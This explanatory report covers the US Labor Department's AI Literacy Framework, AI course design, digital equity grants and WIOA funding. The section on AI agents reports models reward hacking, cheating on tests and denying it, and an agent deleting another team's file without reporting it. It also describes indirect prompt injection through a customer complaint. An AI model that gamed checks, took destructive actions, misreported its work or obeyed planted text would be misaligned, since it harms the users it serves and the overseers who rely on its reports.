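In all five areas, the worker writes a prompt, reads the result and decides what to do with it. An AI agent, by contrast, carries out a task of many steps by itself, using software and accounts. Agents now send email, make purchases and finish long software tasks. The furniture store could connect one to its complaints inbox to sort and answer new messages and issue small refunds. Customers might then receive the replies and refunds before the clerk had checked them.

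The framework never mentions AI agents. They are presumably among the "complex AI systems" that the Department of Labor leaves to people with more advanced skills, so they would be a subject for later courses.

This order has some merit. A clerk who doesn't notice a wrong total in a table is unlikely to notice one in an agent's work, and much of the fifth area applies to agents unchanged. She should still protect customers' data, follow the store's policies and take more care when the stakes are higher. But people can switch on an agent without first taking an advanced course, and when the Department advises them not to treat AI responses as final without review, it assumes that the review comes before any action.

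The Department doesn't appear to have issued guidance on agents since February, but private advisers have begun to offer some. Littler's *Agentic AI in the Workplace* (2026), a November report from an employment law firm, urges companies to treat autonomy as a deliberate design decision, adapt their governance to new laws and keep records. However, the report is written for employers, and the clerk needs practical guidance for everyday work.

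### Permissions and limits

Her first new task is to decide what the agent may do. She could let it read the inbox, write drafts, send messages after she approves them, or send them on its own, and each step gives her less chance to catch a mistake. For complaints, a sensible start would be to let it read and draft but not send. If that goes well for a month, she might let it acknowledge new complaints on its own while she still approves any message that admits fault or offers money.

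A limit can be an instruction or a technical barrier. "Never refund more than $50" is an instruction, which the agent may misread or fail to follow. If the store's payment system rejects any refund above $50, the limit holds regardless of what the agent does. The clerk should use barriers wherever the software offers them and also cap the daily total, since a hundred refunds of $50 come to $5,000.

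*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study from the security firm Dreadnode, tested how well instructions prevent cheating by giving 22 models a set of hacking exercises under three different prompts. Under the strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviors and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cheating fell from 33.0 percent to 8.5 percent. But eight models still passed exercises by cheating, and the instructions made four models cheat more often. Agents in hacking exercises have unusual opportunities to cheat, so the percentages probably don't carry over to a furniture store. They are still a good reason not to rely on a sentence in a prompt to protect the store's bank account.

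Agents that read outside messages bring another risk. A customer, or someone posing as one, could write in a complaint that the agent should ignore its rules and refund the full price. This is called indirect prompt injection, and it works when an agent follows instructions in text it was only supposed to read. A clerk who pastes complaints into a chatbot faces a smaller version of this risk, since the worst result is usually a bad summary.

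An agent with too much access can do damage even without an attacker. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. The website Reward Hacking in the Wild, on a page titled *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, lists 3,607 incidents drawn from public complaints about agents. Most of the incidents were negligible or minor, but 121 were severe, meaning the harm was irreversible or critical. About 17 percent of all the incidents involve destructive actions. Nobody has verified these reports, and people rarely post about an agent that did its job, so the figures don't show how often agents go wrong. The obvious precaution for the clerk is to let the agent archive messages but not delete them.

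### How often agents cheat

AI agents sometimes satisfy the literal wording of a task without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. An agent told to "close all open complaints" could mark them as closed without resolving them. The Department's account of AI errors includes false claims, gaps and faulty logic, but not this kind of failure.

The security startup Gray Swan published the most useful comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. It shows how often agents based on 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal, the scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. Agents were counted as cheating if they tampered with the scoring, reached a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossed a boundary they should have respected.

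OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. Another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had the highest rate, at 62.8 percent. If the clerk's work resembled the test scenarios and she gave an agent 200 tasks a month, she could expect GPT-6.2 Astra to cheat once or twice a month and Gemini 4 Hydrogen about 37 times. Her real tasks may offer fewer shortcuts, so the ranking is more informative than the rates.

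The choice of model therefore matters a lot, and the maker's name isn't a reliable way to choose one. None of the 25 examples covers choosing a tool. A small store could reasonably ask its software supplier which model an agent uses and look up that model's result.

The clerk should look at the sent messages and the refund records, which the agent shouldn't be able to edit, because asking the agent what it did isn't enough. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK government's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it when asked.

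How she describes the check may also matter. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round. Agents that saw a teammate's cheat often copied it, even when it was labeled as rejected. If the clerk finds that an agent has closed complaints without answering them, she should remove that work from any shared record before other agents read it, because marking it as wrong may not be enough.

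### Work that is too long to reread

The evaluator METR measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the time people need for software tasks that the model solves half the time (Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). The original chart showed this horizon doubling every four months, which means growing eightfold in a year, for example from one hour to a full working day. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in November (2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer, and some abilities are still improving exponentially.

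The exact horizons are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time hardly changes under different assumptions, but that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An eight-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 3.5 to 18 hours, and even 3.5 hours of work is more than most people would want to reread line by line.

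A time horizon also doesn't measure reliability on a particular job. By definition, a model fails half the tasks of that length. Progress on tasks with checkable answers doesn't fully carry over to tasks that require judgment, either. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The clerk might trust an agent to sort complaints long before she trusted it to choose a delivery company.

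The Department's method for checking is to review the output, which the clerk could do with twelve complaints. If an agent sorts 1,200, she can pick 30 at random, sort them herself and compare. If the agent gets one in six wrong, as the chatbot did, the chance that her sample contains no errors is (5/6)³⁰, or about 0.4 percent, so she would almost certainly notice. If it gets one in a hundred wrong, that chance is (99/100)³⁰, or about 74 percent.

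A sample of this size will usually catch common errors but often miss rare ones, so the clerk should also search for the rare cases that matter most, such as complaints that mention an injury or a lawyer, and read all of them. She should choose her sample after the agent has finished, so that it can't treat the items she will check differently from the rest.

Work beyond the user's skill is harder to check. The clerk might ask an agent to write a program that sorts complaints. She can't read code, so she couldn't judge the program by looking through it. The Department recommends that workers apply their own knowledge and judgment, but she has little that is relevant to code.

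She can still test the program by running it on the twelve complaints she sorted by hand and comparing the answers. She shouldn't show the agent all twelve, because it could write a program that passes the test just by including the answers. The test is more informative if she holds back six, along with a few tricky complaints she makes up, such as one about a late refund for an order that also arrived late. The test won't show whether the program also sends customers' addresses to an outside service. She needs someone who can read the code to check that, and if the store has no one who can, she would do better to keep the program away from real customer data.

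## The seven delivery principles and what a course built on them looks like

The second half of the framework is about teaching. Under its seven delivery principles, courses should give learners hands-on practice, set that practice in the context of a job, build human skills alongside AI skills, deal with missing prerequisites, lead to further learning, prepare the managers and counselors who support learners, and stay easy to update.

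Few instructors would object to any of these principles, but it is hard to follow all of them at once in a short course. Suppose a local workforce board plans a six-hour course for 20 job seekers, in three weekly sessions at a job center with a computer lab. Eleven want office work, six want warehouse jobs and three want to work in home care. Four have no computer at home.

### Practice and context

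Under "Enable Experiential Learning", the Department says people learn AI best by using it on actual tasks. It suggests exercises with good and bad prompts, live feedback, comparisons between AI and human work, and tasks that get gradually harder.

The board therefore drops its planned lecture on the history of AI. Learners begin with a poor prompt, "Write me a cover letter", and improve it in several rounds. Then they compare the result with a letter a person wrote for the same job. Live feedback takes the most staff time. In a 50-minute exercise, one instructor can give each of 20 learners only two and a half minutes, so the board has the learners work in pairs and adds a second staff member.

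"Embed Learning in Context" means teaching with the tools, tasks and vocabulary of the learner's own job. The Department also suggests aligning a course with a particular employer's systems and policies. This works better for current employees than for job seekers, who have no employer yet. But all 20 learners are applying for jobs, so the board builds the first session around job applications and saves occupational tasks for the second.

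### One industry or interchangeable modules

The board could go further and build the whole course around warehousing, with documents from a local employer. The six future warehouse workers would probably learn more that way, but the other 14 would learn less. The course would also quickly become outdated if the employer changed its software.

The last principle, "Design for Agility", is in tension with tailoring training to people's jobs. The Department wants flexible units that programs can swap, expand or reorder as the technology changes. Generic units, such as "summarize this document", are the easiest to swap but the least like the work people do in their jobs.

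A reasonable compromise is to keep the steps of an exercise the same and change the documents to suit each group's work. In the second session, every learner turns a page of messy notes into a short report and checks it against the notes. The office group works from notes on a meeting, the warehouse group from notes on a week of damaged shipments, and the home care group from notes on visits to invented clients. The board has to write and maintain three sets of materials instead of one, and the home care set needs an extra page on the privacy of health information.

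Reordering causes a smaller problem, because tasks can't get steadily harder if learners can take them in any order. The board therefore keeps the three sessions in sequence and swaps material only within them.

The board leaves screenshots of chatbot menus out of the handouts to make them easier to update, and the instructor reruns every exercise a week before each course. The board has learners practice checking saved AI outputs with known mistakes, because a live chatbot might not make any that day. Saved outputs are less realistic, but they give every learner the same errors to find.

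### Human skills, next steps and staff

The Department describes AI tools as "amplifiers of human input", so under "Build Complementary Human Skills" it wants courses to exercise critical thinking, creativity, communication and knowledge of the field. It also suggests practice with ambiguous situations where learners must apply their own or an organization's values.

The cover letter exercise can do some of this. The chatbot's draft describes a fictional applicant as a certified forklift operator, but she wrote in her notes only that she worked near forklifts. Learners have to notice the false claim and remove it. The draft also describes her year of caring for her sick father as "independent consulting", and the class discusses whether she could honestly send that.

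In GovCIO Media & Research's *New DOL Framework Prepares Workers for Human-AI Collaboration*, Amanda Bickerstaff, who heads the nonprofit AI for Education, praised this emphasis on human skills. But six hours won't do much for anyone's general critical thinking. Lack of field knowledge is a particular problem for people changing careers, who are the least likely to notice when a report on their new field is wrong.

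To follow "Create Pathways for Continued Learning," the board reserves the last 20 minutes for next steps. The Department's examples range from learning the tools of a particular occupation to becoming a prompt engineer. Most of these learners would get more from learning occupational tools, perhaps in a spreadsheet course at the community college. Further training may matter more than it did when the Department drafted the framework. AI literacy was the top skill in LinkedIn's 2025 report on rising skills, but GovCIO Media & Research noted that the 2026 edition found employers looking for more advanced abilities, such as developing and deploying AI systems.

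Finally, "Prepare Enabling Roles" covers the people who help learners before and after the course. The Department says they need training designed for their own roles. The board's instructor and two career counselors each spend four hours doing the exercises and preparing for likely questions, such as whether employers mind applications written with AI. The total of 12 staff hours is twice the length of the course, but it is probably worthwhile because learners may not get much help later from their employers. More than half of the hiring managers in a 2025 survey that HR Dive cited said they lacked the resources to train workers on AI effectively.

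The board ends up with this timetable:

| Session | Minutes | Activity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Find the errors in a saved AI summary, as a starting measure |
| 1 | 20 | Decide which details in an applicant's file to keep out of a chatbot |
| 1 | 50 | Improve a poor prompt for a cover letter |
| 1 | 30 | Compare the draft with a letter written by a person |
| 2 | 90 | Turn notes from the chosen occupation into a report and check it |
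| 2 | 30 | Discuss the forklift and consulting claims |
| 3 | 80 | Practice checking saved outputs, from easy to hard |
| 3 | 20 | Find the errors in a second summary, as a closing measure |
| 3 | 20 | Choose a next step with a counselor |

### Prerequisites

Under "Address Prerequisites to AI Literacy", the Department names three things that learners need for AI training but may lack: digital skills, a device and broadband. It advises programs to start with a simple diagnostic, offer "light-touch refreshers" on basic skills, and consider public computer labs, material designed for phones, or lessons that people can take at any time.

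At registration, the board asks each person to open a new tab, find a downloaded file and copy a paragraph from one document to another. Watching people do this takes five minutes and is more reliable than asking whether they are "good with computers". The board invites those who struggle to a separate two-hour session in the lab. Teaching these skills in the first hour of the course would take up a sixth of the course, even for learners who don't need the help.

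The four learners without computers can use the lab during class but not between classes. Most people have a phone, but comparing a report with its source, one of the main things the course teaches, is awkward on a small screen. The board decides to set no homework that requires a computer and to open the lab on two afternoons a week. The four learners still have to travel there to practice, which the other 16 can do at home.

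Four out of 20 is plausible. Digitunity (2025), a nonprofit that promotes computer ownership, found from 2023 census data that one in seven US households had no large-screen computer. At that rate, about three people in a class of 20 would have none.

However, the board may be underestimating the broadband problem. In a Pew Research Center survey from January to June 2026, 78 percent of adults had broadband at home, but the figure was 57 percent for those with household incomes under $30,000 and 92 percent for those at $100,000 or more. If all 20 job seekers came from the lowest income group, eight or nine of them would probably have no home broadband. Many would go online by phone. In 2025, 34 percent of adults in that group had a smartphone but no home broadband, according to Pew Research Center's *What we know about internet use, smartphone ownership and digital divides*. The registration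 form should therefore ask about the internet connection as well as the computer.

Figures on skills are older and less direct. In 2020, the National Skills Coalition, which campaigns for job training, reported that 13 percent of workers had no digital skills and another 18 percent had very limited ones. The common claim that one in three workers lacks basic digital skills comes from these figures, which cover only people who had jobs at the time.

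NCES's *U.S. Adults Score on Par With International Average in Literacy Skills* (2024) reports results from the latest federal survey of adult skills, conducted in 2023. In that survey, 32 percent of adults fell below the baseline in adaptive problem solving, a broader ability than using a computer, and 28 percent scored at the lowest levels in literacy, up from 19 percent in 2017. The literacy figure may matter more for this course, because learners spend most of the six hours reading and the Department doesn't list reading among the prerequisites. A chatbot can read its answer aloud, but someone who can barely read will still find it hard to check a report against a page of notes.

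For learners who are furthest behind, a refresher is unlikely to be enough. RAND's *This Digital Skills Training Tripled Job Rates. Why Didn't It Survive?* (2025) describes a free course in Washington and Baltimore that gave disadvantaged adults 24 hours of instruction in basic computer skills such as using email, files and online forms. That is four times as long as the board's entire AI course, for material the Department treats as a refresher. Among the almost 300 participants RAND followed, employment rose from 14 percent to 40 percent within two months of finishing. RAND's commentary mentions no comparison group, and some participants would have found work anyway, so the course doesn't account for the whole increase. Byte Back, the nonprofit that ran the course, closed in 2024 because it couldn't attract lasting funding.

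### What happened to the digital equity grants

Congress had set aside money for this kind of training in the Digital Equity Act of 2021, which provided $2.75 billion to expand internet access and skills. That included $1.25 billion in competitive grants, mostly for cities and nonprofits, and $1.44 billion for states. On May 8, 2025, President Trump announced that he was ending the Act's programs, and the Commerce Department terminated the competitive grants the next day.

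The government's reason was that the Act discriminated by race. The law lists groups that the grants should help, including members of racial or ethnic minority groups as well as veterans, older people, rural residents and people with disabilities. The solicitor general told Congress in March 2026 that including racial and ethnic minorities was unconstitutional under the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious college admissions. KFF Health News' *Rural Americans Wait After Judge Delivers Mixed Ruling on Digital Equity Dollars* reports that a government lawyer later argued in court that Congress had not identified any specific discrimination in the broadband industry. Trump had already called the program a "RACIST and ILLEGAL" giveaway in a post that Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Ending of $2.5 Billion Digital Equity Grant Draws Suit* (2025) quotes.

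The National Digital Inclusion Alliance, a nonprofit that lost an award of nearly $26 million, sued in October 2025. It argued that a president can't cancel a program that Congress has created and funded. Its director, Angela Siefer, also defended the racial category, saying in StateScoop's *NTIA plans to restore some Digital Equity Act funding after court battle* (2026) that Congress had listed minorities to make sure nobody excluded them again.

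Each side won something. In *National Digital Inclusion Alliance v. Donald Trump et al* (2026), Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled on July 15 that the racial category was unconstitutional but that the rest of the competitive program could continue without it. The government had already conceded, at least at that stage of the case, that the president can't cancel a law just because he disagrees with its policy, and had promised to restore the program if the court removed the category. Route Fifty's *Judge reinstates digital equity grants* (2026) reported that a spokesperson for the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the agency in charge, welcomed the finding that the Act had discriminated.

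In late October, the government told the court that it was on track to open a new round of competitive grants in December, according to *NTIA 'On Track' for December Digital Equity Funding Round* (Neenan, 2026). The new round may look quite different from the old one. *Federal Digital Equity Funding is Restored, But Changes are in Store* (Treschitta and Bergson-Shilcock, 2026) points out that agencies have wide discretion to design a grant program within the law. KFF Health News reported that Siefer's group will have to reapply for its award.

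The states' $1.44 billion is less certain because the lawsuit didn't cover it. In a separate case that July, 24 states won a ruling that the administration had misused a budget regulation to withdraw federal funds (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison wins ruling protecting billions in critical federal funding*, 2026). The ruling might eventually help, but in August Treschitta and Bergson-Shilcock knew of no suit by states to release the digital equity money.

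The delay has affected local programs. A community group in western Ohio, due to share in the alliance's award, is looking for other money to keep its "digital navigators", who teach unemployed and homeless people to look for work and housing online. The board would want people like these navigators for its preparatory session. The Department of Labor didn't cancel these grants, and the stated objection was to the racial category, not to teaching computer skills. But when the department advised programs in February 2026 to deal with gaps in skills and broadband, the main federal grants for doing so had been frozen for nine months.

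### What "measurable" leaves open

The Department wants each program to choose the approach that "best drives measurable AI skill development outcomes". In the seventh principle, it also suggests evaluating whether participants gain practical skills they can transfer to other settings, but it doesn't say how. The framework has no test, scale of levels, minimum number of hours or required outcome measure, so a provider could claim to follow it with either a 40-minute video and one prompt exercise or a 24-hour course.

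The case for this flexibility is that a national test of chatbot skills could be out of date within a year, and small providers might teach little beyond what it covered. But a board that has to choose between two courses gets no help in comparing them.

The timetable begins and ends with an error-finding exercise so that the board can still measure something useful. Each learner gets a page of notes and an AI summary containing 12 statements, four of them false, and marks the false ones. The board needs two versions. Half the class takes version A first and half takes version B first, so that a difference in difficulty doesn't look like learning. The board also has to count the true statements that learners mark as false, because someone who marked all 12 would catch every error.

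Suppose the average learner finds 1.6 of the four errors at the start and 2.9 at the end, with no increase in false alarms. That would be decent evidence that the class got better at checking summaries. It wouldn't show that they could still do it three months later, or that the course helped them get jobs. A survey of their confidence would be easier to run, but people can become more confident without getting better at checking.

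The result could also make the certificate more informative. An employer learns more from "Found at least three of four errors in an AI-written summary," which describes something the person did, than from "Completed six hours of AI literacy training," which shows only attendance.

Certifications are another option. Tosa, which sells them, says that AI certifications typically test applied competence in ethical and responsible use, that this reflects the framework's priorities, and that certifications can strengthen grant applications. The framework has no procedure for approving credentials, so any company can call its exam aligned. A board considering one should look at the exam tasks, especially whether candidates have to find mistakes in real outputs or just answer multiple-choice questions about hallucinations.

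### A longer alternative for Colorado

*Establishing the Colorado Applied AI Workforce Initiative* (Hill, 2026) fills in most of what the Department left open. In the proposal, which the Federation of American Scientists published in August, Hill asks Colorado's next governor to set up a pilot for 1,000 people in one metropolitan and one rural region. Job seekers, local government workers and employees of smaller organizations could take part.

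The course would last 24 hours over six weeks: 12 hours of instruction, eight of guided building and testing, and four of final testing, demonstration and feedback. Each learner would build an AI agent for one narrow task, such as drafting notices to residents from county policy. The agent could look things up or simulate an action, but it couldn't change live records or make decisions on its own. Learners would also have to compare using the agent with doing the task without AI, and they could still pass if they concluded that doing it without AI was better.

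An independent assessor would score a live demonstration and a short oral defense. Learners would have to pass all six of the proposal's competencies, with one chance to revise, and would receive a record they could show to any employer. Nobody would need their own computer, account or internet connection at home, because workforce centers, libraries and colleges would provide them. This is stricter than the Department's approach to prerequisites, which is a list of options to consider.

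All this costs more. The spending limit is $2.8 million, or $2,800 per place. Building an agent is also a hard first project for someone who has just learned to copy and paste, so some of the board's 20 job seekers would need a basic course first.

Hill also sets conditions for expanding the program across the state. At least 75 percent of those who enroll must complete it, at least half of the completers must get an opportunity to use AI at work, and at least 60 percent of those with an opportunity must have documented use. If 1,000 people enrolled, the pilot could meet these conditions with 750 completers, 375 people with an opportunity and 225 with documented use, fewer than a quarter of those who enrolled.

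An independent evaluator would collect data when people enroll and again 120 days after they pass, but the proposal includes no comparison group. Some participants would have started using AI at work without the course. They could be a large share of the 225, since a Gallup survey that Hill cites found that 52 percent of US employees were already using AI in their jobs by the second quarter of 2026.

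## How training money and state policy carry the framework

The AI Literacy Framework provides no funding. A workforce board that wants to run the six-hour course for 20 job seekers has to pay for it from its regular budget, most of which comes from WIOA. ETA had already explained how boards could do this in TEGL 03-25, the August 2025 letter. ETA gave boards no new powers in the letter but showed where AI training fits in existing WIOA programs.

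The legal argument rests on the Department of Labor's view that digital literacy includes AI. WIOA allows state boards to support digital literacy efforts. It also directs local boards to find better ways of serving people who face barriers to employment, such as improving their digital skills. The Department's view is a fair reading of the 2014 law, but it means that AI training has to fit into categories that Congress wrote for other purposes.

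### Youth programs

The WIOA youth program serves 16- to 24-year-olds who are out of school and face barriers to employment, and low-income students aged 14 to 21. Each local program must include 14 kinds of service, which the law calls program elements. ETA placed AI training under three of them:

- General lessons on using AI count as preparation for college or further training.
- Information about careers in AI, or about how an industry uses it, counts as labor market information.
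- Training in AI for a particular occupation counts as occupational skills training.

The first category is a slightly odd fit for a basic course, since a 19-year-old may want to go straight to work. The label probably matters more for the program's accounting than for the learner.

Local areas must also spend at least 20 percent of their youth funds on work experience. For an area with $5 million in youth funds, that is at least $1 million, enough for 250 summer placements if each costs $4,000 in wages and supervision.

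ETA encourages local areas to look for placements in AI-related occupations and in jobs that may involve AI, but the 20 percent rule covers any work experience. A summer at a garden center counts as much as a summer checking AI-written product descriptions for an online store, so the area could meet its $1 million minimum every year without any placements that involve AI.

### Adults and dislocated workers

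The programs for adults and dislocated workers pay for career services and for training, and AI can fit under either.

Career services include short courses that prepare people for work, and ETA noted that these courses can build digital skills. The six-hour course is one of these courses, so the board can run it at the job center for participants who would find or keep a job more easily with AI skills.

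Training, such as a bookkeeping program that includes AI tools, usually takes longer and prepares participants for a particular occupation. Participants normally choose from the state's list of approved programs, called the eligible training provider list. WIOA funds can pay for an AI course on that list as they would for any other listed program.

New courses often won't be on the list yet. The Department of Labor acknowledged this and told local boards that they may consider contracts with colleges or other eligible providers to teach AI skills for in-demand industries and occupations. A contract gets a course running sooner, but the list exists partly to screen out poor programs, so a board that bypasses it has to judge the course itself.

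The adult program is open to anyone aged 18 or older, but people who receive public assistance, have low incomes or lack basic skills get priority for training. The furniture store clerk, who already has a job, would probably have to wait behind them.

### The governor's reserve

A governor can set aside up to 15 percent of a state's youth, adult and dislocated worker funding for statewide activities. In TEGL 03-25, ETA named demonstration projects and innovative programs on AI as allowable uses of this money. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act Adult, Dislocated Worker, and Youth Activities Program* (2026), the letter announcing this year's amounts, adds that the law's list of permitted activities is illustrative, so governors have a good deal of freedom in choosing what to fund.

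If a state receives $40 million, the governor may reserve up to $6 million of it. The state may also keep up to 25 percent of its dislocated worker money for "rapid response" teams, which help workers during layoffs and plant closings.

| Program | State receives | Governor's reserve, at most | Rapid response, at most | Left for local areas, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youth | $13.0 million | $1.95 million | None | $11.05 million |
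| Adult | $12.0 million | $1.80 million | None | $10.20 million |
| Dislocated worker | $15.0 million | $2.25 million | $3.75 million | $9.00 million |
| Total | $40.0 million | $6.00 million | $3.75 million | $30.25 million |

The governor can't spend the whole $6 million on AI, because the reserve must also cover statewide activities that the law requires. Still, it is probably the easiest money to use for something new, because a governor can fund one pilot and see whether it works, while local boards have to keep job centers open.

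In Colorado, for example, the youth allotment for this program year is $14.5 million, so the reserve from that program alone could be nearly $2.2 million, and the adult and dislocated worker programs would add to it. The pilot Hill proposed for the state would cost up to $2.8 million. The governor could plausibly fund it from the reserve without waiting for a federal grant.

### How much money there is

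Congress appropriated about $3.2 billion for the three programs for the program year that began in July 2026, about $2.9 billion of which goes to the states. The amounts below come from the U.S. Department of Labor's *Program Year (PY) 2026 Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA) Title I* (2026). The estimates of participants and costs come from the department's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*, which uses average costs from two years earlier.

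| Program | Appropriation | To the states | Expected participants | Average cost per participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youth | $948 million | $930 million | 121,539 | $7,801 |
| Adult | $876 million | $873 million | 247,335 | $3,540 |
| Dislocated worker | $1,396 million | $1,095 million | 187,108 | $7,463 |

Most of the gap in the last row is a national reserve of almost $300 million, which the Department uses to respond to mass layoffs and disasters and to fund some other grants.

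The three programs together should reach about 556,000 people, or somewhat fewer if some enroll in more than one. The US labor force is roughly 170 million, so even if every participant took an AI course, WIOA would reach about one worker in 300 each year, while the Department says every worker will need AI literacy.

AI courses also compete for money with everything else that WIOA pays for. This doesn't matter much for a short course, which is cheap, but it matters more for a long one. Hill's 24-hour course would cost up to $2,800 per place, which is 79 percent of what the adult program spends on an average participant. A board that bought it for every participant would have little left for other training, such as truck-driving lessons.

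The formula that divides the money among states has nothing to do with AI either, so a state where employers are adopting AI quickly gets no extra money for that reason. For the youth program, the formula is based on the numbers of unemployed people and disadvantaged young people. The total rose by 1 percent this year, but U.S. Department of Labor figures show Colorado's youth allotment rising by 31 percent and Illinois's falling by 9 percent.

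Timing also limits what states can spend. The U.S. Department of Labor planned to wait until October 1, three months into the program year, to release about 81 percent of the adult money and 78 percent of the dislocated worker money. Over the summer, the $40 million state would have about $2.3 million of its $12 million for adults.

### The proposal to merge the programs

TEGL 03-25 depends on programs that the Trump administration wants to abolish. In its budget request for fiscal year 2027, it asked Congress to replace 12 workforce programs, including all three above, with a single grant called Make America Skilled Again. The grant would be worth $3.4 billion, $1.2 billion (about 26 percent) less than the separate programs received in 2026.

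The administration gives two main reasons for the merger. The U.S. Department of Labor describes the present system as a patchwork in which every program has its own requirements, so states and local areas spend time on compliance and can't easily respond to employers' needs. It also argues that many of the programs have mixed records and that others have never been formally evaluated. *The President's 2027 Budget* presents the merger as a way to give states and localities more control over job training, within a Labor Department budget 25.9 percent smaller than in 2026.

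Critics object to both the cut and the merger. The National Skills Coalition, which campaigns for this funding, argues in *Make America Skilled Again?* (Evans and Treschitta, 2026) that the request repeats proposals that failed the year before and that it would weaken the system workers and businesses depend on. In *Partisan Funding Bill Proposes Deep Cuts to Workforce and Education Programs*, Evans (2026) adds that block grants often accompany or lead to cuts. She also calculates that federal spending on the Department's workforce programs has lost nearly half its real value over 25 years.

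Merging the programs is easier to justify than cutting their funding. A small board that reports separately on several programs could well save money under one set of rules. But WIOA already caps local areas' administrative spending at about 10 percent of their funds, so less paperwork could hardly make up for a 26 percent cut.

In the program year that ended in June 2025, 72.2 percent of people who left the adult program had a job about half a year later, below the target of 73.8 percent. For dislocated workers, the figure was 68.9 percent, below the target of 71.4 percent. Both groups beat their earnings targets. These figures don't measure how many people would have found work without the programs.

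The merger would affect AI training by removing the categories in TEGL 03-25 and the separate money for young people. States could choose to spend more on AI, but the proposed law would set a minimum only for Registered Apprenticeship, at 10 percent of each grant, with nothing set aside for AI literacy.

### What Congress has done so far

Congress rejected the same merger for 2026 and kept funding mostly flat, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Doubles Down on Labor Department Budget Cuts for 2027*. Senator Patty Murray, the senior Democrat on the Senate Appropriations Committee, promised to throw the new request "in the trash" as well.

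The House Appropriations Committee left the merger out of its bill, which it approved in June 2026 by 34 votes to 28, as Ravnitzky-Silberglied (2026) reported for the National Association of Workforce Boards. The bill would cut WIOA's main formula grants by 62 percent. It would end the youth program and leave grants to states for dislocated workers unchanged.

The committee would delay most of the adult program's funding for a year by canceling $712 million due in October 2026 and providing the same amount from October 2027. Evans explains that this would leave adults with only $164 million for the whole program year. The bill had not become law by October 2026, and Congress can't take back money that boards have already spent, so this part of the plan would now be harder to carry out.

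The committee also set aside $15 million for new Workforce Readiness and Artificial Intelligence Innovation Grants, to connect people with high-demand jobs and build skills in AI and computer science. Evans calls this "a drop in the bucket". The bill would cut about $110 from the youth and adult programs that can already pay for AI courses for every dollar it puts into the new grants. The grants appear in the committee's report on an annual spending bill, so they wouldn't make AI literacy part of WIOA itself.

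Both the administration and the House committee would also end federal grants for adult education, worth $715 million in 2026. These grants pay for classes in reading, English and basic computer skills. Many job seekers who aren't ready for an AI course need these classes, and the Department's framework advises programs to address gaps in these skills first.

The final amounts are still undecided, so a board planning a course for next summer can't yet know its budget. In June, Evans thought another year of flat funding was the best likely result. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own version of the bill on November 16. Meanwhile, a stopgap law keeps the government running. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), a proposal dated December 8, would extend that law to March 19, 2027.

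### What Arizona and New Jersey told their boards

States pass federal guidance on to local boards and can add their own rules. Arizona and New Jersey each issued a notice about AI training, and neither requires a board to offer any.

| | Arizona, September 2025 | New Jersey, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes on** | TEGL 03-25 | TEGL 03-25 and the framework's definition and content areas |
| **Encourages** | Reading the letter, looking for ways to add AI training and checking local policies for obstacles | About ten strategies that boards "may" adopt |
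| **Requires** | Nothing | Compliance with existing laws on data breaches |

Arizona's bulletin came out more than four months before the framework. Its most useful contribution is the Arizona Department of Economic Security's finding that nothing in its own WIOA policies would prevent boards from following the federal letter. A cautious local director may well want to know that before spending money on something new. The agency also suggested modest first steps, such as adding an AI module to existing digital skills classes or holding information sessions at job centers.

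The New Jersey Department of Labor's *Artificial Intelligence (“AI”) in the New Jersey Workforce Development System* (2026) suggests that boards assess people's AI literacy when they first enroll, regularly ask local employers what AI skills they need, and train their own staff. It points boards to SkillUp New Jersey, a free online service with at least 130 AI-related courses. It also suggests that boards write policies for how job centers and their contractors use generative AI, a topic the federal framework hardly discusses.

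Assessing people at enrollment is a good idea, but each board would have to find or write its own test. New Jersey also left out the framework's seven delivery principles. It kept the August letter's short paragraph on teaching, so a board that read only the state notice would learn much more about what to teach than about how to teach it.

The state's summary is misleading in one passage. Under the adult and dislocated worker programs, it says that WIOA makes work experience in AI-related fields a priority. In the federal letter, the legal priority applies to the youth program and covers work experience in general, and ETA only encourages the focus on AI. A board that relied on the summary could think the law requires AI placements.

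Neither state set a target for how many people to train or asked boards to report how many they trained. Federal reporting wouldn't provide that number either. It covers participants' employment, earnings, credentials and progress in skills, and how well programs serve employers. Someone who takes an AI course and finds a job is counted the same way as someone who learned welding. A state would have to count people who took AI training separately to know how many there were.

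### What employers have to do

The framework creates no new legal duty for private employers, and the law firms that wrote to them about it broadly agree. Zagger (2026), in *New DOL Guidance Encourages Employer AI Literacy Training*, describes it as voluntary guidance that encourages employers to give staff hands-on training.

Fisher Phillips' *Labor Department Shows Employers How to Boost AI Literacy for Workers* tells employers that the framework creates no legal requirements but "signals DOL's expectations" for AI training. Parker Poe takes a similar view. Ballard Spahr's *Department of Labor Issues “AI Literacy” Framework for Workers, Employers, and Educators* uses the milder word "aspirations".

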